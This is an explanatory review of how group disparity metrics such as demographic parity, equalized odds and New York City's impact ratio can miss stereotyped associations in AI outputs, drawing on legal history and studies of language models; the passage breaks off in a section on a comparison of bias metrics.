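# Disparity Metrics and Stereotyped Associations in AI Outputs: What Group Comparisons Miss and What Distributional Analysis Adds

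## Outcomes, stereotypes and the two kinds of harm

A disparity metric compares an average outcome between groups, such as the rates at which an AI system accepts women and men. Companies, regulators and researchers use these metrics to look for discrimination. Suppose a system that matches applicants to vacancies recommends women and men equally often, but recommends the women for clerical posts and the men for executive ones. An auditor who compares the two recommendation rates will find no gap, even though the recommendations follow a gender stereotype about work.

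The groups in such comparisons are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law, such as race or sex. Researchers often go beyond the groups the law covers, and *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models, also reviews earlier work on caste, geography and partisan affiliation. An outcome is the result an auditor records for each person, such as a hiring decision, a score, or a right or wrong answer. A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a group are like or do. An association is a statistical tendency for a word, role or trait to appear with one group more than another in a model's output. It is a stereotyped association when it matches a social stereotype. The term describes frequencies and implies nothing about whether the model holds beliefs.

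### Allocative and representational harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction that most later work relies on. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, credit them with dividing the harms of machine learning into two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from certain people or groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or erasing way, even if it withholds nothing from anyone.

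Crawford presented the distinction to a large technical audience in a December 2017 keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. According to Gizmodo, Crawford illustrated allocative harm with a hypothetical bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women, and with a real risk-assessment tool that rated black defendants as more dangerous than white ones, so that more of them went to pre-trial detention. Crawford said representational harms "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". The examples, in which no one lost a loan or a job, were Google Photos, which labelled black people as gorillas, and software that misclassified smiling East Asian people as blinking.

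New terms were introduced partly because "bias" already had a technical meaning in machine learning, where it usually refers to errors of estimation or to samples that over- or under-represent a population. In the abstract for her talk *The Trouble with Bias* on the NeurIPS site, Crawford pointed out that the definition changes significantly from one discipline to the next.

The two harms often occur together. Crawford's example was a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements linked a group with crime, which is a representational harm. An employer who saw them when looking up an applicant might reject the applicant, which is an allocative harm. The job-matching system also involves both harms, since executive posts pay better than clerical ones. If the same model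 instead wrote short fictional biographies in which the women were secretaries and the men were executives, the stereotype would be identical, but no real person would lose a job opportunity.

*Redirected, Not Removed* assigns representational harm to generative models, which produce text or images, and allocative harm to the predictive systems that researchers studied earlier. This division fits much of the research, but it does not always hold for the technology, because language models now also act on people's behalf and can discriminate in what they do. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests language-model agents for such discrimination. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, add quality-of-service harm, where a system works less well for some groups than for others.

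### Three measures of outcomes

Most disparity metrics derive from a few definitions. Here, A is a person's group, Ŷ is the system's decision (1 if favourable, 0 if unfavourable) and Y is the correct decision.

Demographic parity is the condition that each group receives the favourable answer at the same rate. For any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

If a bank approves 30% of loan applications from men, it must approve 30% of those from women, regardless of whether the applicants could repay.

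Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in 2016, does take the correct answer into account. The condition must hold for y = 1 and for y = 0:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)

Under equalized odds, a bank approves the same share of women as of men among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. This condition can conflict with demographic parity, under which the bank approves the same share of all female applicants as of all male applicants. If a larger share of the men than of the women would repay, a bank that predicted repayment perfectly and approved only those who would repay would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity. Choosing between the two conditions is partly a choice about what fairness requires.

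The impact ratio puts demographic parity on a scale. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio of group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

A ratio of 1 means that the group does as well as the group that does best. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, use this definition. An employer there may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has computed the ratios within the past year. In a worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.

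The same example shows how much the results depend on which groups are compared. The city requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. No racial or ethnic category on its own has a ratio below 0.84, but in the combined categories, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 relative to white men. That figure is based on 17 applicants, 7 of whom the tool selected, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The city lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

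All of these definitions suit classifiers, programs that give each case one of a few labels, usually yes or no. For tools that give scores instead, the New York rules have the auditor find the median score of the whole sample and compute the share of each group above it, which turns the scores into something close to a yes or no. In the city's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic applicants, 64.2% score above the median, against 37.5% of the white applicants, for a ratio of 0.58. The calculation shows a large gap but doesn't show which qualities earned an applicant a high score.

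### Where the measures came from

The impact ratio is much older than machine learning fairness. It comes from the doctrine of disparate impact in American employment law, under which a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group much more than others. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1991, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

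Under guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) still had these guidelines in force in the 2024 edition of the federal regulations. Many computer scientists know this threshold, called the four-fifths rule, simply as an impact ratio of 0.8. The legal rule allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

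The guidelines' "bottom line" provision also bears directly on the job-matching case. If the whole selection process for a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its separate parts, so a pattern inside the total can escape notice. But there is an exception for procedures that help to continue patterns of job assignment left over from earlier discrimination. The drafters evidently knew that who ends up in which job can matter even when the totals look fine. The guidelines also take the selection process "for a job" as their unit, so an auditor who followed them closely would compute separate rates for the executive and clerical posts.

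The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In an order published in April 2025, President Trump told agencies to deprioritize enforcing laws and regulations to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution. Neither step changed Title VII. Private lawsuits and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and New York State has strengthened its own statute. By October 2026, the EEOC had submitted a proposal to the White House for review that would withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

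### Name swaps, and text with no favourable outcome

An employer's records show who applied and who got the job. A chatbot leaves no comparable record, so researchers create one with a name-swap test. They write a prompt, such as a request to assess a résumé, and change only the name or stated identity. They run each version many times because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Since everything else in the prompt stays fixed, a consistent difference between the two sets of outputs must come from that change. Sweeney's earlier searches used a similar method to compare advertisements rather than model outputs. A name can suggest age or social class as well as race or sex, so a difference between names is not always a difference between the groups the researcher meant to compare.

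When a prompt asks for a hiring decision, a researcher can easily count how often the model recommends an interview under each set of names and compute an impact ratio. But if the prompt is "Write a short biography of this person", the model might describe a nurse from a large family under one name and an engineer who grew up abroad under another. Neither text contains an outcome that corresponds to Ŷ = 1, the favourable decision. A researcher could count engineer as favourable because it pays more, but would then have to make similar judgements about the large family and the childhood abroad, where pay is no guide. Equalized odds is even harder to apply, because it requires a correct answer and an invented person has no correct occupation.

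Researchers usually convert the text into a number in some other way. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) examines one such metric, counterfactual sentiment bias, which uses a separate model to rate how positive or negative the outputs sound and then compares the ratings between groups. The rating model has biases of its own. The paper analyses three metrics meant to capture harmful stereotyping and finds that their methods and scales are not comparable. None has a clear threshold for what is acceptable. A developer therefore has no guide to interpreting a sentiment gap of 0.7, whereas an employer can use the four-fifths rule, whatever its faults, to roughly judge an impact ratio of 0.7.

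### The disagreement about parity

Some argue that a passing score on a disparity metric is weak evidence about stereotypes. Under Crawford's definition, representational harm can occur even when nobody goes without a resource, so measuring who gets the resource does not measure that harm. They can add that reducing the output to yes or no discards the part that contains the stereotype, which in the job-matching case is the kind of post. Conversely, according to *AgentFairBench*, a model can treat groups alike in its language and still treat them differently in its actions, because how its words lead to decisions depends on context. A clean result for either kind of harm is therefore weak evidence about the other.

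The reply is that the auditor in the job-matching case picked the wrong outcome. Had the auditor recorded "recommended for an executive post" in place of "recommended for a post", demographic parity would have failed at once. This is not a contrived rescue. It is close to what the 1978 guidelines require when they treat each job separately, and New York's rules contain a similar provision: where a tool classifies candidates into specified groups, such as leadership styles, the auditor must calculate the ratios for each of those groups. The idea extends to any finite list of roles. Write R for the role that the system assigns, and require for every role r on the list that

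P(R = r | A = a) = P(R = r | A = b)

A system that meets this condition assigns women and men to every role at the same rates, so its assignments cannot contain a stereotyped association between sex and role.

The reply seems right about job matching, but it is less convincing for open-ended text, because someone has to draw up the list of attributes to compare. A recruiter's software may have a dozen job categories, all known beforehand, whereas a biography can mention any occupation, temperament, illness, neighbourhood or family history, and a stereotype may lie in a combination that no one thought to count. An auditor could test thousands of attributes, but some would differ between groups by chance alone. By that stage, the auditor would be comparing whole distributions of text, with parity as one possible standard for judging the result.

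Equal rates are also only one possible choice for that standard. Google's image search once returned almost entirely men for "CEO", and after criticism in 2015 the company reworked the results to be more balanced. Crawford asked in the keynote whose idea of neutrality such corrections follow, and whether "neutral" means the world as it is now, after years of discrimination. Someone who wants the images to match the present workforce and someone who wants equal numbers of women and men could agree on how many of each appear in the results and still disagree about whether the results show a stereotype.

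## What is lost when outputs are reduced to a group average

An auditor computes a disparity metric in four steps: collect the system's outputs for each group, turn each output into a number, average the numbers within each group, and subtract one average from the other. Let Y now stand for a whole output, such as a job recommendation or a page of text, and no longer for the correct decision. Let f be the rule that turns an output into a number. For groups a and b, the metric is

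|E[f(Y) | a] − E[f(Y) | b]|

where E[f(Y) | a] is the average score of the outputs for group a. If f gives 1 to a favourable decision and 0 to anything else, the averages are selection rates and the result is the gap in demographic parity. If f is a sentiment score, the result is a sentiment gap. The impact ratio uses the same averages but divides them. With more than two groups, the auditor also has to boil several averages down to one figure, such as the difference between the highest and the lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call the figure for each group the base metric and the summary across groups the meta-metric.

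The job-matching case shows how much these steps can discard. Suppose the software makes the following recommendations for 100 women and 100 men:

| Recommendation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical post | 50 | 15 |
| Executive post | 10 | 45 |
| No post | 40 | 40 |

The auditor scores any recommendation as 1 and no recommendation as 0. The average is 0.6 for both groups, so the parity gap is 0 and the impact ratio is 1, the best possible results. Yet among the people it recommends, the software recommends one in six women for an executive post, compared with three in four men. Because f gives both kinds of post the same score, no calculation on those scores can recover this difference. Measures that compare all three rows, such as divergence and lift, detect it.

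### Scores that ignore content

Sentiment scores have the same weakness, because they measure how positive a text sounds and not what it is about. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four language models from 2024, since replaced by newer ones, to write profiles of invented people. When only a name indicated the person's sex, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profiles of men and women had the same median sentiment, 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the model made 95.2% of the men engineers, against 22.2% of the women. Most of the other women were teachers, executives, nurses or veterinarians. The model made 21.4% of the women executives and none of the men, which does not fit the usual stereotype.

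The standard deviations of the sentiment scores were also nearly equal (0.04 for men and 0.05 for women), so a more careful comparison of those scores would not have helped. When the prompt stated the person's sex outright, the gap in jobs was much smaller, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making all of the men and 80% of the women engineers, but median sentiment was again equal. Two of the other models, GPT-4o mini and Command R+, wrote slightly more positive profiles of women. An auditor who relied on sentiment would have concluded that those two models mildly favoured women and would have learned nothing about the jobs.

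Flattering stereotypes are a particular problem for average sentiment scores. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, to describe imagined people from 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Average sentiment was very high, at 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4. None of the words that most distinguished one group from another had a negative score. They included "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "strength" and "resilience" for black women. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the image of the strong black woman to psychological distress and poor health, but they did not measure these effects themselves. Their results show that a stereotype can sound positive, but because the averages combine all the groups, they don't show that a comparison between groups would have found no difference.

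Stereotypes of two groups can differ even when both are flattering. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), stories that language models wrote about women stressed warmth, such as an ability to heal others, while stories about men stressed competence. Psychologists often use these two dimensions to describe stereotypes. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, found that sentiment scores were independent of measures of warmth and competence. The paper also suggests, without testing the idea, that sentiment may be getting less useful as a measure because developers train models to avoid a negative tone on sensitive subjects. This training could even out the sentiment scores and leave the stereotypes in place.

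### Equal averages with different spreads

Even when f keeps the relevant information, averaging can remove it. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier scores 11 people between 0 and 1. In one group, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In the other, all six people score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap is zero.

Suppose a bank lends to everyone who scores at least 0.5. It accepts one of the five and all six of the others, a gap of 80 percentage points. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.6, it accepts one of the five and none of the six, and the advantage switches to the other group. Colleges and lenders move their thresholds, for instance when the number of places changes from year to year, so a system that passes at one threshold can fail at the next.

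Han and colleagues conclude that a gap of zero between group averages is necessary for demographic parity but not sufficient. Parity requires the groups' scores to have the same distribution, and the metric misses differences in spread, skew or other features of their shape. The problem can get worse when developers optimize for the metric. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on American census data with a penalty for any gap between women's and men's average scores. The averages became almost equal, but the two sets of scores still had visibly different distributions.

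None of this applies to a score that can only be 0 or 1. If 60% of such scores are 1, then 40% must be 0, so the average describes the whole distribution. The job-matching auditor therefore could not have found the problem by looking at the spread of the scores.

A difference in spread can itself be a stereotype. If half of a model's characters from one group were saints and half were criminals, while all its characters from another group were ordinary people, the average sentiment for the two groups could be equal. A model can also portray one group as much more uniform than another. Cheng and colleagues call portrayals essentialist when they reduce a group to a few fixed traits. The male engineers in the profiles that Wang and colleagues collected come close to this, since one occupation covers 95% of the men, compared with 24% for the most common occupation among the women.

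### Stereotypes that cancel out

Pooling can hide a pattern by adding opposite differences together. In the job-matching example, the men's rate minus the women's is −35 points for clerical posts and +35 points for executive posts. The difference in overall selection rates is the sum of the two, which is zero. For any list of roles, the gaps for the separate roles add up to the gap in the overall rate, so a stereotype that sends women to one job can offset one that sends men to another.

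*Bias after Prompting* (2025) avoids the problem in a test where a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. The paper calculates a separate bias for each occupation, positive if the model leans towards men and negative if it leans towards women. It then averages the absolute values, so opposite biases cannot cancel. A model that leaned 30 points towards men in half the occupations and 30 points towards women in the other half would score 30 instead of 0. But this average doesn't show direction, so a model that reversed every stereotype would get the same score as a model that followed them all.

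Opposite results for different groups can cancel out in an average, just as results for different roles can. Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Augmenting Bias Detection in LLMs Using Topological Data Analysis*, studied GPT-2, an outdated model from 2019, using a benchmark called StereoSet. Each StereoSet example opens with a sentence that mentions a group and continues with a stereotype, the opposite of the stereotype, or something irrelevant. The model's attention heads control how much each word in a passage affects the processing of the others. For each head, the researchers measured how much the attention patterns varied across the stereotypical continuations and across the opposite ones. They took lower variation as a sign that the model had learned that kind of sentence better.

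The bias score, averaged over the groups in each category (gender, profession, race and religion), was not significantly different from zero. But the standard deviation between groups was about ten times as large as the average. In the race category, scores ranged from 1.94 for Sierra Leone to −1.64 for Norway, where a higher score means a more negative representation. Earlier work with StereoSet also found an overall result close to neutral, with GPT-2 preferring the stereotype 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

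This is better evidence about averages than about harm. Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut acknowledge that their score has no direct connection to what the model writes. Random error would also scatter the groups around zero, so a large spread alone does not prove that GPT-2 treats Sierra Leone and Norway differently. The spread does show that the category average is a poor guide to any particular group's score.

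### Subgroups inside broad groups

An auditor who compares women with men, and then black people with white people, can miss a pattern that depends on both sex and race. Suppose a system selects 60% of white women and black men but only 20% of white men and black women, and the four groups are the same size. It then selects 40% of each sex and 40% of each race. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Generated text can contain a similar pattern. In the personas that Cheng and colleagues studied, "curvaceous" and "rhythm" were among the words that most distinguished Latina women, but not among the top words for women in general or for Latin American people in general.

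Splitting groups into subgroups is not always enough, because a summary across the subgroups can hide the difference again. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all now at least a generation old. In one question, shop security staff are talking to a dentist and to a taxi driver with a Latino name, and the model has to say which of them was not involved in theft. Some versions include the information needed to answer, and in the others the correct answer is "unknown".

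Boufaied and colleagues summarized the answers in two ways. For subgroup parity, they took the difference between each subgroup's rate of favourable answers and the overall rate, multiplied it by the subgroup's share of the data, and kept the largest result:

max over subgroups s of |P(favourable) − P(favourable | s)| × P(s)

On the questions that could be answered from the text, this figure was between 0.00 and 0.03 for every model, which looks like near-perfect parity. The other measure, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' chances of getting the same kind of answer. For questions combining race with socioeconomic status, it ranged from 0.36 for Llama 3 to 1.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or ratios of about 1.4 and 3. For questions combining race with gender, it was 2.37 for Llama 3, a ratio of almost 11. It was infinite for the other five models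 because at least one subgroup never received the favourable answer while another sometimes did.

Much of the contrast arises because the formula multiplies a subgroup's gap from the average by its share of the data. A subgroup that makes up 5% of the data and has a rate 40 percentage points below the average contributes only 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. This weighting stops a handful of cases from dominating the result, but it also means that even a strong stereotype about a small group will produce a small number.

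The second measure, by contrast, can overstate disparity. It becomes infinite if even one subgroup has no favourable answers, however few questions there were about that subgroup, and Boufaied and colleagues warn against reading much into the infinite values. Neither measure takes account of which answers were correct, so part of the disparity could come from the way the benchmark distributes correct answers among subgroups. The accuracy figures avoid this problem, but they are mixed. On the questions about race and socioeconomic status, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time when the correct answer fitted a stereotype and 67% of the time when it went against one. The other five models were also more accurate when the correct answer fitted a stereotype. On the questions about race and gender, five of the six models did better when the correct answer went against the stereotype.

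Dividing people into smaller groups also makes each group's average less reliable. Lum and colleagues show that common meta-metrics therefore overstate the differences between groups. On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. Suppose a system selects half the applicants from every group in the long run, and an auditor compares 20 groups of ten people. The highest and lowest selection rates will typically differ by more than 50 percentage points by chance alone. In a widely used benchmark dataset on income, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people. When Lum and colleagues corrected for the overstatement in a test on that dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

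### Choosing a better outcome

A defender of parity can extend the earlier reply about job matching, that the auditor picked the wrong outcome, to all these examples and blame the choice of f. In the worked example, the options look like this:

| What f measures | Women's average | Men's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any post | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Executive post | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Clerical post | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

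With "executive post" as the outcome, the women's impact ratio is 0.22, far below the four-fifths threshold. More generally, if f is 1 for outputs in a set B and 0 for all others, the metric becomes |P(B | a) − P(B | b)|. Two groups have the same distribution of outputs exactly when this difference is zero for every possible B. So whenever a model links a group with some kind of output, demographic parity fails for some outcome. Han and colleagues make a related point about scores, keeping demographic parity as the definition of fairness and rejecting only the usual ways of measuring it.

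Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a more principled way to choose the outcome. They object that standard metrics compare decisions rather than consequences, as if a favourable decision were worth the same to everyone. They would compare expected utility, the average benefit or harm to the people affected. If a clerical post is worth 1, an executive post 3 and no post 0, the women average 0.8 and the men 1.5.

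But utility reflects only how much an outcome is worth. Suppose the two posts were nurse and electrician, with equal pay and equal value to the applicants. Both groups would average 0.6 again, even though the recommendations still followed a stereotype. Expected utility is therefore a better measure of allocative harm than of representational harm.

Someone still has to think of the right B, and there are many candidates. Thirty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a character is married, religious or ill, have more than a billion possible combinations, and a page of text can involve many more than 30 attributes. Cheng and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they took lists of stereotypical attributes of black and white Americans from earlier psychological research and counted how often those words appeared in generated personas. By this measure, GPT-3.5's white personas contained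 more black stereotypes than its black personas did. The model never used the hostile words on the lists, such as "lazy" and "violent", and it used the favourable ones, such as "tall" and "athletic", for white people too.

They then compared the frequency of every word in the personas, which revealed the language of resilience in the portrayals of black women. This partly supports the defender of parity, because once someone has noticed the word "resilience", a parity gap in its frequency can describe the difference. But the researchers found the word in the texts, and an auditor with a fixed list of outcomes might never have tested for it. Their method is also limited to single words and requires the researcher to name the groups in advance, and Cheng and colleagues do not present it as an exhaustive search.

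Parity metrics can detect familiar stereotypes even in open-ended text. Anyone who thought to count engineers in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profiles would have found a 73-point gap between groups. But when a stereotype is unfamiliar, knowing that some f would reveal it does not help anyone find that f.

Some associations may not appear in the tested outputs at all, in which case no choice of f would reveal them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined how several open-weight models internally represent a user's expertise. The user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affected this representation even where tests of the models' behaviour found no disparity. Changing the representation directly changed how the models behaved in a question-answering task and a hiring task. The experiment shows that a hidden association can affect decisions, but not how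 often it does so when no researcher intervenes.

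## How surveys of fairness metrics describe the gap

Surveys of fairness metrics, which collect and classify dozens of published measures, vary widely in how much they support the claim that a system can treat groups equally on average and still stereotype them. Some researchers report data in which a model passes one test and fails another, and some argue that such cases must exist. Others only list stereotypes and unequal outcomes under separate headings. That implies that a test for one is not a test for the other, but it doesn't show how often a system has one problem without the other.

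### Where stereotypes appear in the classifications

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, distinguish nine kinds of harm. Seven are representational: derogatory language, unequal system performance, erasure, exclusionary norms, misrepresentation, stereotyping and toxicity. The other two, direct and indirect discrimination, are allocative. A program that often fails to recognize African American English as English therefore causes representational harm, as does one that produces stereotypes, even though researchers usually detect the recognition failure by comparing error rates between groups. So disparity metrics measure some representational harms as well as allocative ones.

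The survey's definition of stereotyping is "negative, generally immutable abstractions about a labeled social group". On a strict reading, this definition excludes the praise for black women's resilience that Cheng and colleagues found in generated personas, although that praise might still count as misrepresentation.

Gallegos and colleagues define group fairness as keeping the gap between any two groups on some statistic, such as accuracy, within a tolerance that the auditor chooses. They call this definition somewhat weak because it can hide differences between subgroups. They also argue that representational harms are often subtle, and that measuring them in language differs from applying standard fairness techniques, which are mostly designed for classifiers. But they add that researchers can often fit text into the traditional framework by scoring each output and comparing scores between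 groups. This comparison detects a stereotype only if the scores reflect it, and the sentiment scores in the engineer profiles did not.

*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways to evaluate large models that people use through prompts. An evaluator can look at how often the model mentions each group (demographic representation), what it associates with each group (stereotypical association), whether its answer changes when the group changes (counterfactual fairness), or how well it performs for each group (performance disparities). The classification implies a gap between stereotypes and performance disparities by listing them separately.

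The imbalance is clearest in hiring. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measures that researchers apply to recruitment software. Of the 21 in its summary table, 13 concern outcomes, such as selection rates. Three compare accuracy, three measure how much the data reveal about a candidate's group, and one compares salaries. Only one concerns representation, and Fabris and colleagues describe measures of stereotypes as relatively understudied. They attribute much of the field's focus on outcomes to the four-fifths rule.

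The only representational measure, the Gender Bias Score, applies to the wording of job advertisements. It is the number of stereotypically masculine words minus the number of stereotypically feminine words, divided by the larger of the two. An advertisement with eight masculine words and four feminine ones scores 0.5, and one with the numbers reversed scores −0.5. The score may help an employer find wording that discourages women from applying, but it would not detect software that steers women towards clerical posts.

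The salary measure would do better in that case. It matches each candidate to the closest vacancy, looks up the average wage for the role, and compares the averages for women and men in the same industry. Fabris and colleagues imagine a company that monitors its candidate searches with the impact ratio and adds this salary measure. If that company used the job-matching software, it would see a perfect impact ratio but a large salary gap, because executives earn more than clerks. But like expected utility, the salary measure would miss a stereotype about jobs with equal pay.

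The hiring survey also describes stereotypes as a cause of unequal outcomes. Employers may associate leadership with men and care with women, and software trained on their past decisions can learn the same pattern. This partly supports the defenders of parity metrics, since a stereotype that lowers women's selection rate will show up in the impact ratio. The survey argues against relying on outcome measures because they reduce hiring to a single decision, cut off from its context. It does not test how often software with a good impact ratio produces stereotyped recommendations.

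*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies datasets for testing language models in a similar way. It separates "stereotype association" from tests of pronouns and tests of sentiment or classification. All three categories use pairs of nearly identical sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun or the name of a group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they differ mainly in the purpose of the test. The survey also covers defects in the datasets, including "stereotype leakage", but its data on these defects concern the quality of the tests more than any gap between parity and stereotyping in models.

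### Definitions of fairness for text

Because many language tasks have no favourable decision to count, Gallegos and colleagues set out five aims that a language model might meet. They call a word "neutral" if it should have no connection with any group, such as the name of an occupation.

| Aim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | The output stays the same when the prompt no longer identifies the group |
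| Invariance | The outputs for two groups are identical according to some chosen measure |
| Equal social group associations | Each neutral word is equally likely for every group |
| Equal neutral associations | In a neutral context, the words for each group are equally likely |
| Replicated distributions | Each neutral word is as likely for a group as it is in a reference dataset |

A question about a data engineer illustrates a failure of invariance. The model suggests ways to find useful data sources when the engineer is a man, but suggests developing technical skills when the engineer is a woman, as if she lacked them.

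Equal social group associations is the condition closest to demographic parity. For any groups a and b, and every neutral word w, it requires

P(w | a) = P(w | b)

This extends the earlier condition for job roles to the whole neutral vocabulary. It is much stricter than requiring equal selection rates, but it does not rule out every stereotype. Suppose half of a model's female characters are gentle nurses and half are cold engineers, while half of its male characters are cold nurses and half are gentle engineers. Each of the four words is equally common for women and men, yet the model links gentleness with nursing in women and with engineering in men.

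Replicating a reference distribution can conflict with keeping associations equal across groups. If 9% of the women and 1% of the men in the reference data are nurses, a model that replicates the data must mention nursing nine times as often for women, while a model with equal associations must mention it equally often for both. Gallegos and colleagues do not choose between these aims, and they maintain that no universal specification of fairness exists. They warn that some differences in association reflect important knowledge about a group rather than stereotypes. A medical model, for instance, should connect pregnancy with women more than with men. Someone therefore has to decide which words are neutral before the equal-association condition is well defined.

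Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, argue that traditional group metrics do not suit language models, because the metrics require a class label for each person, such as "good credit", whereas language models often generate or interpret text. They cite recommendation letters, which have no such label to compare, in which ChatGPT described someone called Kelly as warm and amiable and someone called Joseph as a natural leader. They therefore redefine group fairness in terms of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. Under this definition, a fair model's embedding of "doctor" should be no closer to male words than to female ones.

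Chu and colleagues argue that the usual disparity metrics cannot be computed, not that they overlook stereotypes. They then include the absence of biased associations in their definition of group fairness. Their premise is too broad, because a language model that shortlists job applicants does produce labels. Gallegos and colleagues point out that demographic parity and equalized odds apply without modification to classification tasks. Chu and colleagues' choice of embeddings is also questionable, because bias in embeddings is a poor predictor of how a model behaves in use.

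### The limits of each class of metric

Both surveys of large language models sort metrics by whether they use the model's embeddings, the probabilities it assigns to words, or the text it generates.

Embedding metrics usually measure how close words for groups are to words for occupations or traits. According to Gallegos and colleagues, several studies have found only weak or inconsistent relationships between these distances and bias in practical tasks. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation. The results also depend on choices such as the template sentences and the words used to represent each group. In 2022, Delobelle and colleagues recommended avoiding embedding metrics altogether.

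With many probability metrics, the evaluator gives the model two sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and checks which the model rates as more likely. Ideally, the model favors the stereotype in 50% of pairs. A model that slightly prefers the stereotype in a pair scores the same on that pair as one that overwhelmingly prefers it. It is also unclear whether a fair model should choose each kind of sentence equally often, since the reversed sentence may describe something harmless. Nearly all of these metrics compare only two groups at a time. Like embedding metrics, they may correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks.

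Metrics computed on generated text are closest to what users see, and they work on models whose internals are not public. Some compare the words that appear with each group, some use a separate classifier to rate the text, and some count words from a prepared list. Their results all depend on how the evaluator generates the text. Changing the output length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, can reverse a conclusion about the same model and dataset.

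Each type has its own blind spots as well:

- Word counts do not distinguish a text that repeats a slur from one that condemns it.
- Classifiers can be biased themselves. Toxicity classifiers disproportionately flag African American English, and sentiment classifiers can rate statements about disabled people as negative when they are not.
- Word lists miss harmful statements made of words that are harmless individually.

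The point about word lists comes close to the claim that a model can score well on a bias metric and still hold a stereotype. But in most of the survey's warnings, Gallegos and colleagues are concerned that an association in a model may be a poor proxy for unequal results when people use it. They do not argue the converse in their chapter on metrics, that equal results may hide associations, so citing the chapter for that claim requires an inference. The inference may be sound, because Gallegos and colleagues rely partly on work by Cabello and colleagues showing that associations and performance gaps can be independent under certain conditions.

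### Data from a comparison of metrics

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) combine a survey with experiments in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, found 26 metrics that met their criteria, and showed that 22 of these are variants of three general forms. One compares pairs of groups, another compares each group with a background such as the whole dataset, and the third compares all the groups at once. In each form, the researcher chooses how to score a set of examples and how to compare the scores, much like the steps described earlier for computing a disparity metric.

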